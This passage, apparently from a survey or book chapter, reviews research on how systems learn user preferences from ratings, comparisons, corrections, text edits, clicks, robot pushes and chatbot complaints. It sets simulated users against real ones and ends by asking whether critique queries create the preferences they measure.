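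Some extra evidence requires no additional answer from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read responses from language models. Using these signals raised the accuracy of a model that predicted their preferences from 55% to 64%. Such signals could supply some of the information that a bare comparison lacks, though they don't identify which feature mattered to the user.

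### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, simulating six kinds of feedback in six walking and swimming tasks, three driving tasks and one robotic manipulation task. Each task has a known reward, which stands in for the user's utility. Most of the feedback concerns clips of 50 steps.

| Feedback | What the simulated person supplies | How the program produces it |
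|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Sorts the clip's true return into one of ten bins |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Compares their true returns |
| Demonstration | A clip of good behaviour | Runs the best of several trained expert agents |
| Correction | A better clip from the same starting point | Runs the experts and keeps the result only if it beats the original |
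| Description | A value for a group of similar situations | Averages their true rewards |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Compares their average true rewards |

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of feedback, using 10,000 clips or groups. They then trained a new agent to maximise the learned reward and measured how well it did on the true reward. Without noise, several kinds of feedback worked well, and comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task.

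To add errors in a consistent way, they disturb the true reward and derive the feedback from the disturbed values. If $v$ is a true value and the possible values run from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, the disturbed value comes from a normal distribution with mean $v$ and standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda\,(v_{\max} - v_{\min})$$

cut off at both ends of the range. Metz and colleagues call the noise level $\beta$, but it works in the opposite direction to the rationality parameter, so $\lambda$ replaces it here. A comparison is wrong whenever the disturbed returns come out in the wrong order. Demonstrations need a separate rule, because they have no score to disturb. The program adds noise to the recorded states and actions instead, without running the agent again to see where the altered actions would have led.

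The same noise level does not affect every kind of feedback equally. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a simulated person comparing the worst possible clip with the best would choose the worst about 22% of the time. If the two clips' returns were 40% and 60% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest, she would be wrong about 44% of the time, and her answer would provide about 0.01 bits of information.

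A description at the same noise level keeps more of its information. The cut-off pulls the noisy values towards the middle, so average scores run from 36% of the way up the range for groups with the lowest reward to 64% for groups with the highest, rising almost linearly in between. The learned reward is therefore compressed but still rises with the true one, and the remaining errors can average out over thousands of groups.

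This fits the results, in which noise affected descriptions least and the models trained on comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. But ratings are numbers too, and the models trained on them also lost more. Descriptions also differ in that each gives the value of a single typical situation, whereas a rating covers 50 steps and the learner has to work out which of them earned it. When the steps from 10,000 clips of 50 steps are sorted into 10,000 groups, each description also summarises about 50 true rewards.

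People can't reliably supply these descriptions. In the trip example, a traveller would have to state that a museum is worth exactly 2 and indoor activities in winter exactly 3. Those two statements would give the system her weights and leave it nothing to learn. A person teaching a walking robot would have to put a value on thousands of combinations of joint angles and speeds, each an average that may never have occurred. Metz and colleagues accept that collecting descriptions from people is difficult.

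Descriptive preferences are a fairer test, because they indicate only which of two groups is better. Their good results suggest that a learner can gain more from judgements about types of situation than from judgements about whole clips. They still rely on someone who knows the average reward of each group. The success of descriptions is also not direct evidence for critique queries, because none of the six kinds of feedback involves naming the feature behind a choice.

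### Why corrections looked worse

The reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than the others did. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the program taking corrections and demonstrations from expert agents, while it calculates the other kinds of feedback directly from the true reward.

Every correction ranks the expert's clip above the learner's. A model can therefore get all these pairs right by recognising the expert, for instance from the way it runs, even if the true reward depends only on speed. It never has to rank two mediocre clips or two good ones. The experts also made mistakes, which the corrections reflect along with the reward.

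These corrections differ from the improvements in coactive learning, where the user might change only one thing. Here the expert replaces the entire clip, possibly with behaviour that has little in common with the original, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered. The result therefore shows a weakness in learning from complete replacements, and that weakness may not apply to small edits.

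An agent could also perform well when the correlation was low. On a task with a humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards matched the true one poorly, especially those learned from demonstrations. On a task with a four-legged robot, the match was close but the agents did worse than expected. A reward model can be wrong about many situations and still lead an agent to behave well, just as the weights (0, 1) were enough to recommend trip Q.

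Corrections were also the weakest kind of feedback in actual performance, though only in preliminary tests on one running task. Every pair of kinds that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, possibly because it stopped the model from relying too heavily on small differences. Combining all six kinds matched the best single kind on the running task but did no better than the average of the six on a walking task.

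### Showing an edit or explaining it

Edits to text are closer to improvement queries, because the user changes a particular draft. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write summaries and emails for a simulated user, also played by GPT-4. The user's taste depended on the type of document. For example, the user preferred bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for summaries of research papers. The writing system was given neither the document type nor the user's taste.

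The CIPHER method asks a language model to explain each substantial edit in words, such as "prefers bullet points". The explanation is, in effect, a guess at the critique the user never gave. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their explanations and adds the result to its instructions. The table shows how many word fragments the user changed in total over 200 documents, for the best version of each method.

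| What the system could use | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Five similar past edits | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Explanations inferred from past edits | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true taste, in words | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Past edits helped with summaries but made almost no difference to emails, while explanations the system inferred from the same edits reduced the editing of emails by 73%. When the system inferred one description of the user's preferences for all documents, the user had to edit summaries more than if the system had learned nothing, because preferences learned from one type of document are often wrong for another.

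The simulation favours this approach, however, because the user's taste was a short list of phrases, which is what CIPHER is designed to infer. A real writer may care about something she can recognise but not put into words. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4, their simulated user, to revise a draft directly, it made changes even if the draft already satisfied its preferences, so they had it check the draft against those preferences first.

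CIPHER was also tested with people on a small scale. A majority of seven evaluators preferred its summaries to those based on past edits in 11 of 15 cases. Three other people edited drafts to fit an assigned taste. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true taste. These results suggest that the gains don't depend entirely on GPT-4 judging its own work, though the researchers still supplied the tastes.

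### Imitating an edit or learning from the difference

Misra and colleagues used the same writing tasks to compare two ways a system can learn from an edit. It can imitate the edited text, or treat the edit as a pairwise comparison in which the user preferred the edited text. Their balance equation gives conditions under which the second approach is justified, and they tested how well each works with language models as users.

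A "strong" user edits each draft to satisfy all her preferences, while a "weak" user edits it to satisfy only a few of them, picked at random. Both want the same final text, but the weak user reaches it more slowly. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's terms, the strong user's feedback has a high $\alpha$ and the weak user's has a lower one.

Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They trained a small language model on these edits and then had a strong user edit its next 200 texts. They measured the amount of editing divided by the length of the draft, which can exceed 1 if the user adds more than the draft contained.

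| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

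How well imitation works depends on how good the edited texts are. On summaries, it nearly halved the amount of editing needed when the edits came from a strong user, but barely helped when they came from a weak one. The theory of Misra and colleagues predicts this. A model that copies half-finished edits learns to write half-finished texts, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Learning from preferences avoids it because this method only assumes that the edited text is better than the draft.

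Treating edits as preferences worked best on emails by weak users and roughly tied with the combined objective on emails by strong users. It did badly on summaries by strong users, where the trained model's output needed more editing than the untrained model's. Misra and colleagues note that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after careful tuning. They trimmed the repetitions for every method before measuring how much editing was needed.

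The combined objective clearly did best on summaries, with a cost of 0.21 for strong users and 0.36 for weak ones. One plausible reason is that the preference objective depends only on the gap in probability between the edited text and the draft. Training can widen this gap while making both texts less likely, which can produce strange outputs. Imitation directly raises the probability of the edited text. However, the combination did no better than an untrained model on emails by weak users, perhaps because its balance between the two objectives was wrong for that task.

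The last row of the table shows a system that tries the three trained models during use and increasingly favours the one whose texts need the least editing. It never came first, but its largest gap to the best method was only about 0.16, almost the same as the combined objective's. When another language model played the user in the final test, most of the pattern held, but the combined objective now beat preferences on emails by strong users, with 0.24 against 0.30.

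These experiments compare different ways of using edits, and none of them tests edits against ordinary comparisons. Even in the "preferences" condition, the user wrote one of the two texts. No condition trained on pairs in which the system wrote both drafts and the user chose between them, which is how developers usually collect comparisons. To find out which kind of feedback teaches more, an experimenter would have to have the same user spend equal time editing drafts and comparing them, then measure how much editing each resulting model's drafts needed.

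## Do real people answer as simulated users do?

Teso and colleagues simulate a user who answers every question, knows the exact features of every option and changes only what she means to change. People searching the web, correcting robots and talking to chatbots depart from this in different ways.

### Clicks as improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims wanted to know whether ordinary clicks could count as improvements. They used records from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates each answered 10 questions with Google. Half the questions asked for information and half for a particular site. On average, a student typed 2.2 queries and clicked 1.8 results per question.

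Nobody asked the students for a better ranking. Shivaswamy and Joachims inferred one by taking the results of the first query and moving to the top everything the student clicked on while working on that question, including results of later queries. Five assessors then ordered the results for each question by relevance, which gave every page a score $r$ from 0 to 5. The quality of a ranking was its discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure in web search:

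$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{1+\log i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of the page in position $i$, so a relevant page adds less the lower it stands.

The inferred ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. The other 30% were ties, mostly because the student clicked only on the top result or on nothing, which left the ranking unchanged. Excluding ties, about one inferred improvement in seven was a mistake. The simulated user of Teso and colleagues misjudges about 3% of randomly chosen changes, and her noise would have to be roughly five times as large to raise that to one in seven. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a student may have wanted something other than what the assessors thought relevant.

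About a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw them with the top two swapped. The inferred rankings were usually improvements in these groups too, and Shivaswamy and Joachims conclude that clicks stay reliable over a wide range of ranking quality.

The reversed lists are weak evidence for this. If Google's order was roughly right, each result in a reversed list is better than everything above it, so even a student who clicked at random would have raised the score by moving results to the top. In the unaltered lists, random clicks would mostly have lowered the score, so the positive result there is stronger evidence of the students' judgement, although some of the gain may come from pages that only a later query turned up. The study shows that the gain was positive, but not what fraction of the possible gain the students achieved, which is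 what $\alpha$ measures.

### Training a robot until it is good enough

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, five students trained a robot called Baxter to move groceries at a checkout, and two trained another robot to do household chores. Each student worked through ten tasks and gave feedback until satisfied. A student could go down a ranked list of the robot's candidate motions and click on the first that was better than the top one. She could also take hold of Baxter's arm and move one point of its path, which takes more effort than clicking.

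The students training Baxter picked from the list about three times per task and moved the arm about twice, which took 5.5 minutes on average. Their average ratings of the final motions ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5. After about five pieces of feedback, the motions were better than those of a system trained in advance on experts' ratings, though two students disliked that system's motions from the start, possibly because their tastes differed from the experts'.

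A user who had trained the robot until she was satisfied gave a rating of 3.0, which suggests that people stop well before the best option. A simulated user usually keeps finding improvements until little is left to gain. When a person accepts a mediocre motion, her answer adds slack to the regret bound, even if her earlier answers were good.

Picking from a list is close to a comparison, since the robot generated every candidate. The researchers suspect it is easier than adjusting an arm with many joints. On harder tasks, students moved the arm more often, because they could fix the exact point that was wrong. People may therefore prefer to pick a better option if the system can show one, and otherwise make their own. The study shows that coactive learning can work with people, but it had too few participants to give more than a rough idea of how well.

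### Corrections that change too much

Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may tilt the cup by accident. Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two colleagues designed a learning method to address this problem. They write in their abstract, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), that "real users do not provide optimal corrections".

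*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) sets out such a method in detail. The robot first works out what complete path the push implies. The preference perceptron, with a fixed step size, would then adjust the weight of every feature that differs between this path and the planned one, including the tilt. The alternative rule assumes that the person is trying to correct one thing at a time, and updates only the feature that changed most:

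$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ \bigl|\phi_i(\bar{x}) - \phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

With this rule, the robot guesses what it would otherwise ask the user in a critique query, and the guess can be wrong. Suppose a user pushes the cup 0.3 closer to the table and accidentally tilts it by 0.5, on scales that make the two features comparable. The robot then learns only about the tilt.

The researchers compared the two rules with a simulated person who wants the cup lower but also tends to pull it towards her own body. When the robot updated every weight, she had to correct it in 5.24 time steps on average, because it first learned to come closer to her, which she then had to undo. When it updated one weight, she had to correct it in 3.56. With a simulated person whose corrections had no side effects, the two rules did equally well. The result shows how unintended corrections add to the person's work, but because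 the researchers chose the bias, it doesn't show how common such corrections are.

In tests with a real arm, too, a robot that learned from pushes required less effort and time from participants than one that yielded to each push and then returned to its plan. But each of these tasks had only one weight to learn, so a push's side effects on other features could not distort what the robot learned.

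Bobu and colleagues have more direct evidence of unintended learning. They asked participants to push a robot once during a task. Pushes that the robot's features explained poorly still changed the values of those features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as equally reliable learned things nobody had meant to teach it. Among the pushes that its features explained well, the estimated rationality parameter varied widely, whereas most simulations give all users the same noise level.

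Corrections can also depend on one another. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that people often need several corrections to fix a robot's complicated motion, and may give up an immediate improvement for a better result later. Suppose a traveller wants to turn the summer walking tour S into a winter stay at the baths, and changes the season first. A winter walking tour is worth no more to her than S, but a learner that treats each edit as a separate improvement will infer that she likes winter. In their experiments with people, users conveyed their objective best when the robot considered the whole sequence.

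### When people choose to step in

Unlike a simulated user, who speaks when the system asks, a person watching a robot decides when to intervene. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) examined what that decision reveals, using 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

Wang turned each correction into two sets of pairwise comparisons. The first set ranks the corrected path above the path the robot had planned. The second ranks each moment before the intervention above the next, on the theory that people step in after things have been getting worse. The first set was particularly useful for inferring where the object should go. The second was more useful for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the first. A system that used both sets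 did about as well on each task as the better set alone, and its performance held up for people whose corrections it had not trained on.

The preference perceptron does not use this timing, and it learns nothing from rounds in which the user leaves the proposal unchanged. Wang's results suggest that both the timing and these rounds contain usable information, although no robot in the study acted on the values it had learned.

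The same data raise doubts about linear utility. Wang tried both weighted sums and small neural networks as value functions, using the same features. On a measure of mismatch between the inferred and the true goal, where 0 is perfect, the best weighted sum scored 1.57 and the best network 0.07. Better features might have closed the gap, but nearly all simulated users in coactive learning are given linear utilities, so a designer who tests only on them will not discover that the features are inadequate.

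### Complaints to a chatbot

Chat logs contain feedback from people who were not taking part in a teaching experiment. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. Some users corrected the answer, but others only said that it was wrong, asked for more detail or rephrased the request. When a user only rephrases the request, the system has to infer both that something was wrong and what it was.

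Such feedback is hard to recognise. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to classify every user message in these conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, its labels matched the human ones only 55% of the time. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In one of the two collections, much of the praise was for complying with harmful requests.

The table breaks down the mixed results of training on the content of such complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. Liu and colleagues then trained two smaller models on these answers.

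| Model and source of conversations | Short questions: without complaint → with | Longer, complex questions: without complaint → with |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest for the lower scores on longer questions is that these questions already specify what the user wants. A model trained on answers to complaints learns to anticipate unstated wishes, which helps with vague requests but gets in the way with precise ones.

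A complaint may also apply only to the request that prompted it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each message into parts and classifies each part by how it relates to the original task. If every valid answer must satisfy a part, as with a factual correction, the system changes its default behaviour. If a part only selects among valid answers, as with a request for a kitchen analogy, a second component learns when such a refinement is appropriate. The system learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

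Coactive Critiquing also has to determine how broadly a critique applies. "I prefer indoor activities" could be true in general or only in winter, and the system has to record the right one. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, likewise warn against treating all teaching signals alike, because feedback may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help.

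### Does the question create the preference?

All the errors so far can occur only if the user has a fixed set of true weights. But the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Part of the evidence is that the form of the question can reverse the answer. For example, people tend to choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second.

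A critique query seems particularly open to this objection, because it asks for a reason whether or not the user had one. Suppose a traveller values museums at 2 and has no view about being indoors in winter. She replaces the museum trip P with the baths, Q, because she likes the photograph. When the system asks why Q is better, she says it is nice to be indoors in winter. After saying this, she starts to look for indoor options, and the weight she gives to being indoors rises from 0 to 3. Recommending Q has a regret of 2 by her original weights. By her new weights, recommending Q has a regret of 0 and recommending P has a regret of 1. The system records a successful discovery whichever weights are used to calculate regret.

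One reply is that the mathematics can tolerate some construction. Suppose that the system has all the features and that the user's weights change $k$ times without changing the length of the weight vector. We can apply the 2012 proof separately to each period between changes. The gains in a period that runs from round $s$ to round $s'$ equal the product of her current weights with the change in the system's weights, which cannot be longer than $2R\sqrt{s'} + 2R\sqrt{s}$. If we add up the periods and measure regret by the weights she has at the time, we get

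$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; (2k+1)\,\frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

If a user forms a criterion once and then keeps it, the learning term is at most three times as large and still shrinks to zero. If every question changed what she wanted, $k$ would grow as fast as $T$ and the bound would give no guarantee.

Another reply is that the user may need help forming a criterion. If the traveller still cares about being indoors in winter when she books her next holiday, and endorses that criterion on reflection, the system served her well by learning it, wherever it came from.

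Neither reply addresses the possibility that different dialogues would create different criteria. If another system had shown her restaurants first, she might have come to care about food. Either system could reach zero regret as measured by the weights she ended up with, so we can't tell from low regret whether a system learned what she wants or steered her towards what it happened to show.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would first estimate people's weights from ordinary choices, then ask everyone for an improvement and a random half for a critique as well. Later, everyone would choose between new options that differ in the features people had named or were likely to name. Both groups should give a criterion the same weight if asking for a critique only reveals it, but the group asked for a critique should give it more weight if asking creates it. Repeating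 the test after some weeks would show whether the effect lasts. Varying the first proposals at random would show whether the criteria people end up with depend on where the dialogue began.

The studies with people provide little evidence on this, partly because several of them assigned the goal. In the study of pushes in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, for instance, the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the motion it implied. The grocery study let its five students follow their own taste, and each also rated the motions that the others had trained. If training had given each student a distinct taste, they should have clearly favoured their own results, but they rated their own motions only about 0.2 points higher on average, and two of the five preferred the others'. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and people have more room to invent reasons when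 choosing a holiday than when judging the path of an egg carton. If the experiment showed that criteria created by a question fade within weeks, a system would need to let the features it learns from critiques expire, or ask about them again before relying on them.
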